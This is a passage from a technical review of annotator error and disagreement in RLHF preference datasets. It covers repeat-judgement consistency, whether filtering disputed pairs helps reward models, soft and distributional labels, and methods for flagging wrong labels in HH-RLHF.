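Ghafouri and colleagues also argue against relying on richer statistical models to absorb the noise, for example by estimating each annotator's reliability. They say a single noise model cannot deal with both missing opinions, which call for exclusion, and badly worded questions, which call for rewriting. They add that the errors lean towards permissiveness, which standard noise models handle poorly. This bias matters less for preference pairs, because someone who is equally lenient towards both responses will still choose the same one.

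Independent random errors average out in large datasets, but more labels will not remove an effect that biases many annotators in the same direction, such as a preference for whichever response comes first. The PluriHarms results suggest that wording may have such an effect, at least for the reactor prompts.

A simpler explanation is that annotators weren't paying attention, and Ghafouri and colleagues attribute some of the PRISM cases to careless reading. But they also report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with the content. PluriHarms excluded anyone who failed any of three attention checks, but the median session lasted 65 minutes, so annotators could still have lapsed between checks.

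Nobody has yet shown whether filtering or weighting annotations by consistency improves a reward model. The evidence so far justifies measuring consistency but not discarding data because of it.

### A repeat test with preference pairs

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closer to the question because it repeated actual comparisons between responses. Its participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. The model had seen personal information about the participant when writing one answer but not the other. Ten people returned three days later and judged 75 of the same comparisons without seeing their earlier choices:

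| Strength of original preference | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

People plausibly repeat strong preferences more often, but this sample is too small to establish that. The 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 22 points.

The 68% probably understates how often people would repeat a forced choice. Participants could also answer "about the same" (a tie), and switching to that answer counted as a failure to repeat. The published counts do not separate these switches from reversals. In the main dataset, 18% of judgements were ties. If the same share of repeats were ties, people would have repeated their original choice in about 83% of the remaining cases.

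*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only strong preferences to train and test its reward model, and describes the model's 72.8% accuracy as approaching the 73.9% repeat rate. The model may have room to improve by more than that 1.1-point gap, because a repeat rate, like agreement between two people, is not an accuracy ceiling. By the earlier formula, if the repeat rate is 73.9%, the ceiling could be anywhere from 73.9% to about 85%.

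### Changes in an annotator's state

Annotators may also change their answers because their own state has changed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained strain, for example from reading about abuse or suicide, could shift which responses annotators prefer. They predict that annotators under strain will favour responses that offer immediate emotional validation. Their definition of an annotator's state also includes attention, so the idea could extend to fatigue.

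The paper presents a hypothesis, five predictions and a pilot plan, but no data. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and the authors say direct evidence from preference work is limited.

They calculate that if strain affects a fraction f of labels and changes the probability of choosing a response by δ, the overall probability shifts by f × δ. With 20% of labels affected and a change of 15 percentage points, the shift is 3 points, and collecting more labels under the same conditions would not reduce it.

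Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest checking whether annotators' preferences change with session length, breaks or recent exposure to distressing prompts. Their proposed pilot would instead measure the emotional style of three versions of an open language model, and they acknowledge that it could not show whether annotators' states caused any differences.

Repeated comparisons would test the idea more directly. Suppose annotators judge 1,000 pairs early in their work and again after long exposure, and they change 320 of their choices. If the changes are random, about half should go towards the more validating response. A split of 190 to 130 would be more than three standard errors from even, which would suggest drift. The researchers would also need a comparison group that had no such exposure, since practice alone might change annotators' preferences.

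### A cheap design

A more precise estimate needs more repeats. At a repeat rate of 68%, the standard error formula given earlier gives a 95% margin of error of 10.6 percentage points for 75 independent repeats, or an interval of 57% to 79%. With 1,000 independent repeats, the margin is 2.9 points and the interval is 65% to 71%.

These intervals are too narrow if a few people supply all the repeats, because some people are more consistent than others. A standard correction, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use for groups of annotators who share working conditions, divides the total number of repeats by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. Here m is the number of repeats per person and ρ measures how similar one person's results are to each other. With ρ at 0.1, an illustrative value, the margins become:

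| Design | Equivalent independent repeats | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 75 repeats from 10 people | 45 | 14 points |
| 1,000 repeats from 10 people | 92 | 10 points |
| 1,000 repeats from 100 people | 526 | 4 points |

Having 100 people each repeat ten annotations would therefore give a usable estimate for a whole dataset. At the 50 cents per annotation that Ghafouri and colleagues use in their example, this would cost $500. Developers should pick the pairs at random, wait several days before repeating them, and require annotators to choose a response and rate how strongly they prefer it. Swapping the order of the two responses in half of the repeats would also measure the effect of order to within about 6 points, at no extra cost.

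The same repeats are much less useful for judging individuals. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes software that combines each person's self-agreement with their agreement with others into a reliability score. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. If a developer requires 15 matches out of 20, someone who guesses will pass 2% of the time, and someone who repeats 90% of their choices will pass 99% of the time. But if a typical annotator repeats 68% of their choices, this rule will reject about two thirds of typical annotators.

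## Whether disagreement is error or a difference in values

Few preference datasets contain repeated judgements, so developers often treat disagreement between annotators as the sign of a bad label. NVIDIA dropped the judgements that fitted worst from HelpSteer3, for example. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, describe annotators' differing tastes in detail and caution as a source of noise in HH-RLHF. The argument for filtering has three steps:

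1. When annotators disagree about a pair, at least one of them has made an error.
2. Wrong labels make a reward model less accurate.
3. Dropping disputed pairs, or annotators who often disagree with the rest, therefore makes the reward model more accurate.

### One split vote, four causes

Suppose a user writes, "I can't sleep. What should I do?" Response A lists ten remedies, including a non-prescription sleeping pill. Response B is short and sympathetic, suggests a breathing exercise, and recommends a doctor if the problem lasts. Three annotators choose A as more helpful and one chooses B. At least four things could explain the odd vote:

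- The annotator was careless. They skimmed response A or clicked the wrong button, and would choose A on a second look.
- The prompt was underspecified. The annotator pictured someone lying awake at 3 a.m., while the others pictured someone who had slept badly for months.
- The annotator read the instructions differently. They took "helpful" to mean supportive, and the others took it to mean informative.
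- The annotator has different values. All four understood the task in the same way, but this one thinks a chatbot should not suggest medicines.

Among the causes of disagreement, only carelessness produces a label error, which is a label the annotator would withdraw on careful reading. A careless label needs replacing, and an underspecified prompt needs more context. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that personalised models may suit a real difference in values, whereas different readings of "helpful" call for a better question.

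### What annotators disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied disputed pairs of responses in two datasets and released the individual annotators' labels for both. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and the full version of HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. They counted a pair as disputed if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 were disputed.

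They drew up a list of ten causes from 100 disputed pairs per dataset. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more pairs from each dataset, with a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6. A pair could have several causes:

| Apparent cause of the dispute | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
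| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes or garbled text in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotator error. Their method cannot fully support this, because they inferred the causes from the text instead of asking the annotators. Their list of causes has no entry for annotator carelessness (the last row refers to mistakes in the responses). If one response is long and the other short, the pair would probably count as a disagreement about length even if one annotator had clicked the wrong button.

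Annotators can disagree on a large share of pairs even if they all want the same thing. If four annotators always had the same preference but 10% of their labels were flipped at random, they would split on 34% of pairs. Only about one in seven of those splits would be 2–2, so frequent even splits would be evidence against random error as the explanation.

### Labels that annotators withdraw

A more direct method is to ask annotators to reconsider. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a text implies a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each reason, including their own, made sense, without being told who wrote it.

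Annotators upheld 88.6% of their own reasons. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who gave it for that item rejected their own reason. They counted each label once per item, however many people gave it, and 129 of the 878 labels (15%) were errors by this standard. Removing these labels reduced the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50 and raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50.

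If each item has at least one valid label, these figures mean that roughly a third of the extra labels were errors and that annotators stood by the other two thirds. The split may differ for preference pairs, where correctness is less clear. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also chose items that earlier annotators had disagreed on, and some of their own annotators may have withdrawn a defensible label after reading the others' reasons.

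### Experiments on filtering

Disputed pairs carry information even when labels are noisy. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer the better response in every pair. If each pair gets three labels, the labels will be split on 48% of pairs, but the majority will favour the better response in 80% of those. Dropping every disputed pair would discard nearly half the data, most of which a majority vote would label correctly.

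OpenAI's summarisation project tested two ways of filtering labels. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to rate their confidence on a nine-point scale and found each labeller's confidence level above which labels should match the researchers' choices 80% of the time. Labels below that level were less useful for training, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Excluding labellers with poorer agreement did not help either. The paper gives no figures for these tests. OpenAI had already screened its labellers and fired the worst performers, so a less carefully managed project might see different results.

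Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the comparisons that several people had labelled in the same dataset. Agreement varied widely. For example, 22 labellers split 11–11 over two summaries of a post about a road trip, but were unanimous about another pair. They built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a spread of agreement levels, and one selected at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons.

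The spread of agreement levels gave the highest accuracy and the lowest-agreement set gave the worst, although the paper shows the accuracies only in a chart. Gooding and Mansoor also compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

| Training comparisons | Coherence | Relevance | Fluency | Factual consistency |
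|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

The set with a spread of agreement levels gave the best results for coherence and relevance, but the highest-agreement set was much better for factual consistency. These differences may not be reliable. Gooding and Mansoor acknowledge that the random set resembled the spread set, yet the models trained on these two sets had correlations with factual consistency of 0.69 and 0.35. The poor results for the lowest-agreement set are easier to explain, since the label is close to random when annotators are evenly divided on a pair.

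*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of a chatbot that plays characters in social conversations, reports a more direct test of filtering. Three annotators judged each pair of responses, and the developers trained reward models on different selections of the labels. On unanimous test pairs, the accuracy of a model that compares two responses directly rose from 67.1% before training to 72.9% when trained on unanimous pairs only, 72.1% on every label including conflicting ones, and 72.5% on one random label per pair. The differences were equally small for a model that scores each response separately.

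Filtering therefore gained almost nothing over training on one random label per pair, although it required three times as many labels. The developers warn that this may not hold for tasks that depend on facts, because they measured how engaging responses were.

Agreement was more useful for choosing test pairs. When the developers tested the same models against one random label per pair, training seemed to raise accuracy by only 1.5 to 2.4 points, compared with 5 to 6 points on unanimous pairs. In 2020, OpenAI similarly used only high-confidence labels to choose between reward models. A test on unanimous pairs is less noisy, but it doesn't show how a model handles disputed ones.

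*RE-PO* (2025) provides some evidence that disagreement is error. The method estimates how reliable each of MultiPref's 227 annotators is and gives less weight to labels from the less reliable ones. Language models trained with these weights did better than models trained with equal weights on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses an AI judge, and a second AI judge gave similar results. But the method reduces some annotators' influence without removing them, and an annotator can receive a low weight for holding unusual views as well as for carelessness. AI judges may also share the majority's tastes, in which case the benchmark would not reveal the loss of minority views.

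### When filtering is justified

Some labels should be removed. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excludes 151 of 972 judgements (15.5%) because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other abnormal behaviour. These checks target carelessness directly, so they do not exclude people for disagreeing. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) similarly removes only labels that logically contradict one another, and keeps cases where annotators agree on the better response but differ on how good the other response is.

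Disagreement is also more likely to reflect error when questions have correct answers. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared trained in-house experts with annotators hired from the general public on 209 items, including general knowledge, logic and mathematics. Each group judged whether the first response was better than, worse than or the same as the second. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of items and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the remaining 25.5%, only one group saw a tie, so most disagreements were about whether one response was better at all, rather than which one.

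The researchers also asked GPT-4 to judge 85 items, chosen mainly because the experts and the public had disagreed on them. It agreed with the experts on 64% and with the public on 44%. The experts may have caught mistakes that the public missed, or they and GPT-4 may have shared a standard. The paper's main text unfairly compares the 64% with the 70% agreement between the human groups, implying that AI annotators are less reliable, even though GPT-4 judged a harder selection of items.

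On safety questions, a developer may need one standard even where reasonable people disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that any two of the AI annotators it tested gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of items in BeaverTails, a safety dataset. If training labels depend on which annotator judged each item, the trained model may refuse one request and comply with a similar one.

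Disputed safety pairs are often the borderline cases that a safety standard has to settle, so dropping them would leave those cases unsettled. A written rule can settle them. If the rule is to refuse whenever any annotator objects to complying, a 3–1 vote for complying becomes a label in favour of refusing.

### A single score on a disputed pair

A reward model that gives each response a single score can only rank one response above another or score them equally. If 60% of people prefer response A to response B, a policy trained to maximise the score will tend to produce responses like A every time, even for the 40% who prefer B. Filtering such pairs out of the training data doesn't prevent this, because the model will still score similar responses based on what it learned from the remaining pairs.

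Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2 to predict the annotators' combined helpfulness scores, from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed on which was better, and by nearly as much, 1.34 points, when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. When most annotators saw a tie, the difference was 0.86 points.

They also checked whether a small score difference could identify disputed pairs. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a method ranks a random disputed pair as more contested than a random agreed pair, so guessing scores 0.5. Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and training them on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote did not help. In theory, a Bradley-Terry model trained on all the votes should give disputed pairs smaller score differences, but these models evidently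 had not learned which pairs people would dispute.

### Keeping disagreement in the training data

The simplest alternative to filtering is to train on the share of votes, known as a soft label. If a share p of annotators chose response A, the loss becomes:

loss = −p × log P(A beats B) − (1 − p) × log P(B beats A)

For a 3–1 vote, the soft label p is 0.75, and the loss is lowest when the score difference is about 1.1. With a majority label, p would be 1, and training would keep pushing the scores further apart. Training on one randomly drawn vote at each step has the same average effect as a soft label, but *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows that this makes updates more erratic, especially on contested items.

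A soft label based on only a few votes is a rough estimate of p, since four people choosing at random between two answers will split 3–1 half of the time. Soft labels also suit matters of opinion better than matters of fact. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) set the soft label for each step in a solution to the share of eight AI-generated continuations that succeeded. After filtering the data, the researchers found that right-or-wrong labels worked much better than soft ones.

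A second option is to predict a distribution of scores for each response, as Zhang and colleagues did by having a model predict an average and a standard deviation. The difference between two responses' scores then has its own distribution, which they divided into a tie (within 0.5 of zero), a slight preference (0.5 to 1.5 either way) and a significant preference (beyond 1.5 either way). This distinguishes pairs that a single score per response would treat alike. If the difference averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, about 90% of annotators should call a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, only 20% should call a tie, and 45% should have a significant preference for one response or the other.

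This model predicted preferences about as accurately as the Bradley-Terry models, and its AUROC was 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A model that predicted the share of annotators giving each score from 1 to 5 had an AUROC of 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These results are only modestly better than guessing, so a developer who used either model to remove disputed pairs would make many mistakes.

Simple choices between responses do not contain enough information to fit such a model, because doubling every average and standard deviation would leave the predicted choices unchanged. The fixed boundaries between ties, slight preferences and significant preferences set the scale. An earlier version that ignored those ratings predicted preferences less accurately (53% on MultiPref, compared with 66%). *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses the problem by adding rough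 quality labels, such as good, normal and bad. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows a distribution with several peaks, which could represent two opposed groups. Its predictions had several peaks more often for responses that annotators disagreed about.

The third option is to model the annotators. Older methods estimate each person's reliability from how often they match the consensus, so a minority view can be scored as carelessness. For example, a careful annotator whose group disagrees with the majority on 30% of pairs would get the same reliability score as a majority-group annotator who tosses a coin on 60% of pairs, because both depart from the consensus 30% of the time.

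*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses annotators' group membership to separate error from differences in values. Its model assumes that each group has its own correct label for an item, and that each annotator either gives that label or answers carelessly. In a test on simulated data with 150 annotators, 20% of them in a minority group, and five labels per item, the model's reliability estimates correlated at 0.81 with the annotators' true reliability, compared with 0.58 for an older method, MACE.

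The simulation favoured the new model because the simulated groups fit its assumption, whereas real groups contain people who disagree with each other. Ivey and colleagues also found that the model overestimated disagreement between groups when there was very little, so it could suggest a difference in values where none exists.

| Alternative to filtering | What the dataset needs | Main weakness |
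|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | Several separate labels per pair | Treats a near-tie and two opposed camps alike |
| Distribution of scores | Ratings of quality or strength of preference, ideally from several people | So far identifies disputes only modestly well |
| Reliability of each annotator | Annotator identifiers and many labels per person | Can mistake a minority view for carelessness |
| Labels for each group | Annotator identifiers and group membership | Ignores disagreement within groups |

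### Separating the causes in a dataset

Vote counts alone cannot separate the four causes. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, acknowledges that a 2–1 split could reflect a real difference in standards or one person misreading the post. Repeated labels, written reasons and small changes to the task are more informative:

| Cause | Same annotator judges the pair again | Written reasons | Change that should settle the dispute |
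|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Often changes their choice | Missing, or don't fit the responses | A second look |
| Underspecified prompt | Changes only if they picture a different user | Mention different users or situations | More detail in the prompt |
| Different reading of the instructions | Usually repeats their choice | Praise different qualities | A definition of "helpful" |
| Different values | Usually repeats their choice | Accept the same facts but rank them differently | None of these |

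For the question about sleep, a researcher could add that the user has slept badly for months, then define "helpful" as "informative". If the annotator still prefers response B and objects to the sleeping pill, a difference in values is the best explanation. Annotators can invent a reason after choosing, so whether their choice changes when the task changes is stronger evidence than their stated reasons alone.

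A few repeated questions may be enough to detect carelessness. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of what people want household robots to do, had participants repeat 20 of 1,800 scenarios. It weights participants by how consistently they answered, not by how closely they matched other people.

Researchers can use annotator identifiers to check whether the same people always take the same side. If they also know which groups annotators belong to, they can test for differential item functioning, where people who otherwise judge alike respond differently to a particular item because of their group. Suppose two groups each choose the more cautious response in 60% of all pairs, but for pairs about medicines, one group chooses it 80% of the time and the other 40%. Their general level of caution cannot explain that gap. The test doesn't show whether the groups read the instructions differently or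 hold different values, so Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend interviewing annotators.

Pooling everyone's labels can hide differences between groups. *AltRA-Test* (2026) found that four AI judges were acceptable substitutes for a mixed pool of safety annotators, but three of them failed when compared with Latinx annotators alone. Searching for differences item by item can instead produce false positives. Testing 13 groups on 100 pairs involves 1,300 comparisons, and about 65 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the groups did not differ. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing whole categories of pairs, such as refusals or medical advice, and repeating any positive result with new annotators.

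## Finding wrong labels when each pair was labelled once

Most large preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, have only one label for most pairs, so researchers cannot measure agreement between annotators or count split votes. Instead, they compare each label with the one a model gives, measure its effect on a trained reward model, or compare it with the labels of similar pairs. These methods flag labels that may be wrong, and people have to reread the pairs to find out how many are.

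### Relabelling by a language model

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, had GPT-4 judge HH-RLHF pairs four times each. They classed a label as "same" if GPT-4 picked the chosen response at least three times, "opposite" if it picked the rejected response at least three times, and "vague" if it split 2–2. Three further categories covered pairs with a toxic chosen response, two identical responses or an empty response:

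| Category | Training set (76,256 pairs) | Harmless test set (2,307 pairs) | One helpful test set (1,134 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 67.8% | 34.6% | 51.5% |
| Opposite | 27.5% | 21.0% | 42.2% |
| Vague | 3.1% | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| Toxic | 0.8% | 39.1% | 0.5% |
| Repetitive | 0.7% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Empty | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Only a small share of the training set is toxic, which suggests that most of its comparisons are about helpfulness. Liu and colleagues dropped the last four categories and published the rest as CHH-RLHF, presumably with the "opposite" labels reversed.

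Treating GPT-4 as the standard is circular, because it counts the annotator as wrong whenever the two differ. They differed on 28.8% of the "same" and "opposite" training pairs. If GPT-4 and the annotators were each right 82.5% of the time, independently, they would differ about that often (2 × 0.825 × 0.175 ≈ 0.289). GPT-4 would be wrong in half of those disagreements, so reversing the labels would create as many errors as it removed. If GPT-4 were right 95% of the time, with the same rate of disagreement, about 87% of the reversals would be correct. Asking GPT-4 four times cannot distinguish these two possibilities, because it measures GPT-4's consistency, not its accuracy.

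The prompt always listed the annotator's choice first, so if GPT-4 tended to favour the first response, it would agree with the annotator too often and miss some wrong labels. The prompt also told GPT-4 to weigh helpfulness and harmlessness equally, whereas Anthropic's workers had judged one or the other. Some "opposite" labels may therefore be correct under the original instructions.

The evidence that the cleaning worked is also partly circular, because it relies on scores from Starling-34B, a reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings. Liu and colleagues trained language models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses preference pairs without a separate reward model. Using the cleaned data raised the average Starling-34B score from −10.1 to −9.4 for one model and from −9.3 to −9.0 for another.

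### A committee of reward models

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, used eight highly ranked public reward models instead of one judge. They counted how many of the eight agreed with each HH-RLHF label:

| Reward models that agree with the label | Helpful pairs | Harmless pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
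| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

Three people then reviewed 40 pairs from each group. They could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad. In one pair, no reward model scored the chosen response higher than the rejected one. The user had asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen response told the user to talk to the dog and let it say what it needed, while the rejected one suggested a bed and toys.

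In the group with no agreement, Yeh and colleagues judged that 64% of the pairs where most reviewers opposed the original label were mislabelled. They attributed only 2% of the disagreements among reviewers to mislabelling, and most of the rest to different thresholds (37%), different criteria (29%) or subjective questions (28%). Where reviewers called both responses bad, the usual reasons were that both gave harmful advice (39%) or both contained false or irrelevant content (36%).

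Yeh and colleagues say that low or no agreement on over 25% of the dataset implies a high degree of unreliability, but that 25% is not an error rate. Even if 64% of the whole no-agreement group were mislabelled, those pairs would make up 4.6% of the dataset. The other groups must contain some errors too, but the review suggests that many of the disputed pairs in those groups are close calls or have two bad responses.

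Many public reward models learn from the same datasets, such as UltraFeedback, so the votes of eight models are not independent. If they were, and each model agreed with 75% of labels, all eight would agree with the label on 10% of pairs, and none would agree with it on about one pair in 65,000. The actual figures are 37% and 7%. Easy pairs and wrong labels account for some of the difference, but shared biases would produce the same pattern.

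### Tracing the effect of each label

Influence functions estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used them to find harmful labels in four steps:

1. Train a reward model on the dataset.
2. Assemble a small set of trusted pairs.
3. For each training pair, estimate whether giving it more weight would raise or lower the loss on the trusted set.
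4. Inspect the pairs that would raise the loss most.

The estimate in the third step is:

influence = −(gradient of trusted loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the training pair's loss)

A gradient gives the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises a loss fastest. Learning from a pair moves the parameters in the opposite direction to that pair's gradient. If this move would raise the loss on the trusted data, the pair's influence is positive and its label is suspect. The matrix H adjusts for how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Each gradient took up 160 megabytes, so Min and colleagues compressed it to 256 kilobytes. Compressing the gradients for 100,000 pairs took 11.1 hours, and calculating the influences then took 92 seconds.

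They first planted errors in 15,000 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF. In one experiment they reversed 6.6% of the labels to favour longer responses, and in another they reversed 4.2% to favour responses that flattered or agreed with the user. Influence scores detected the reversed labels with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.71, compared with about 0.6 for other scoring methods.

They then had people check the original, unaltered labels of the 100 most suspect pairs and of 100 random pairs:

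| Pairs checked | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most suspect | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The method found errors more than three times as often as random selection would. However, reversing all 100 labels it flagged would have corrected 47 and made 38 correct ones wrong, so the list is better used to choose which pairs people should reread.

The trusted set determines what the method can find. To detect length bias, Min and colleagues used 2,629 pairs whose chosen responses were both helpful and short. With such a set, the method tends to flag annotators who chose the longer response, even when they were right, and may miss errors unrelated to length. Fifty trusted pairs were enough when they resembled the training data, but a trusted set from HelpSteer2 reduced the AUROC to 0.62.

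### Contradictions between similar pairs

Suppose two users ask how to get into a locked car. For the first request, an annotator prefers the response with instructions. For the second, another annotator prefers the refusal. Each label looks reasonable alone, but together they train a reward model to prefer opposite responses to similar requests. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) searched HH-RLHF for such conflicts.

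For each of 160,800 training pairs, they found the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts. They had a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, predict the annotator's choice, first without help and then after seeing each similar pair and its label as an example. The effect of an example is:

shift = log(probability of the recorded label with the example) − log(probability without it)

If an example lowers the probability from 60% to 20%, the shift is log(0.2 / 0.6), or about −1.1. Song and colleagues averaged the shifts for each pair, compared each average with those of neighbouring pairs, and flagged the 8,500 most extreme pairs. Some of these had large positive shifts, typically where the model had initially given the recorded label a very low probability. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the neighbour that contradicted it most and decided whether either label was wrong.

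Gemini attributed the error to the flagged pair in 32.4% of cases, compared with 14.9% for randomly selected pairs. A version for HelpSteer2, which has quality ratings instead of simple choices, confirmed contradictions in 18 of 70 candidates, compared with 4 of 70 random ones.

These counts depend heavily on which model is the judge. In HH-RLHF's test set, Gemini confirmed 191 errors. When two other companies' models judged the same cases, all three confirmed only 38. Any two of the models agreed on 60% to 68% of the cases.

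Song and colleagues also trained a policy with DPO and used it as a reward model, scoring each response by how much more likely training had made it. The policy agreed with 71% of a clean sample of its training labels but only 41% of the confirmed contradictions. This shows that the contradictory labels conflict with the rest of the data, but they aren't necessarily errors, since a careful annotator with unusual views would also produce labels that are hard for a model to learn.

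### An estimate of the error rate

Random samples estimate the share of wrong labels better than lists of suspect labels do. People found 13 errors in 100 random helpfulness pairs (with a margin of error of about seven percentage points), which is similar to Gemini's 14.9%. Both figures are well below the 27.5% that GPT-4 called "opposite".

If wrong labels were the only source of noise, a 13% error rate would still allow a reward model to reach 87% accuracy, well above the ceiling of about 75% to 80% suggested by the agreement figures for HH-RLHF. Ties explain much of the difference. A model that shared the reviewers' judgement would match the 69 correct labels and about half of the 18 ties, or 78% of the sample. By this rough estimate, ties lower the accuracy a model can reach on HH-RLHF by about 9 percentage points, compared with 13 for wrong labels.

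### Corrupting labels on purpose

A different approach is to add known errors and measure how much they harm training. When Shen and colleagues swapped labels, accuracy held up fairly well until they had swapped 30% to 40% of them, though the models' confidence began falling earlier.

Both effects follow from the arithmetic of random swaps. If a share P of annotators prefer response A and a fraction f of labels are swapped, the share of labels favouring A becomes:

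P × (1 − f) + (1 − P) × f = 0.5 + (1 − 2f) × (P − 0.5)

For a pair where 90% of annotators prefer A, this gives:

| Labels swapped | Labels favouring A | Score difference that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

Most labels still favour A until half are swapped, so a model with unlimited data would keep ranking A first. Its pairwise accuracy would not change, even though the gap between the scores would shrink. With limited data, the gap eventually becomes too small to detect. For closely matched responses, the number of labels needed to detect which is better grows by a factor of about 1 / (1 − 2f)², where f is the fraction of labels swapped. This factor is about 6 when 30% are swapped and 25 when 40% are.

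With 30% of labels swapped, a Llama 2 model trained on HH-RLHF had the worst result, keeping 79% of the best accuracy. The chat version of that model kept 92.7%, but Meta had already trained it on part of HH-RLHF. On UltraFeedback, every model kept at least 93%.

Noise made the model less overconfident, which lowered its average calibration error, the gap between predicted probabilities and actual results. For UltraFeedback, this error fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when 30% of labels were swapped. The drop does not mean that the model predicted preferences better. Shen and colleagues entered every pair in both orders, so a model that always predicted 50% would have had no calibration error.

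Their analysis of response similarity offers an alternative to their suggestion that HH-RLHF was noisier to begin with. HH-RLHF has many more pairs with similar responses than UltraFeedback, and these produce close calls even when no annotator makes a mistake. Training only on pairs with dissimilar responses often helped their smallest model (350 million parameters) but made little difference to models with a billion or more.

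The results on dataset size suggest that developers can often discard suspect labels without much harm. Models trained on HH-RLHF needed only 10% to 25% of the data to reach 95% of their full accuracy, although those trained on PKU-SafeRLHF needed at least half. On RewardBench, a public test of reward models, more training data often brought no improvement. For safety, 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF were more useful than 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

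A reward model's robustness to randomly swapped labels is weak evidence that it is robust to systematic errors. Suppose 10% of pairs concern medicines, and annotators choose the worse response in all of them. The overall error rate is 10%, but the model learns the wrong rule for medicines, and more data of the same kind will reinforce it. Swapping 10% of labels at random cannot reproduce this problem, because most labels on every topic would still be correct.

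Label noise may also harm policies more than you would expect from pairwise accuracy. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that a 10-point increase in label noise could lower a trained model's win rate by 30 points. Filtering out low-confidence data helped considerably, but only against certain types of noise.

### Checks during collection

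Developers can also catch careless annotators before their labels enter a dataset by mixing in pairs with known answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, chose these pairs by finding where a reward model's predicted probability was furthest from 50%. In most of the six datasets they examined, the model matched over 90% of the human labels on the tenth of pairs with its most certain predictions.

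The researchers tested the idea on 90 paid annotators. Some of the checks were real pairs, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". For each type, they compared annotators who passed every check with those who failed at least one. The two groups differed more in accuracy on ordinary pairs when the checks were real pairs, although the paper shows the results only in charts. An explicit instruction is easy to recognise, so annotators can pass these checks and still be careless elsewhere.

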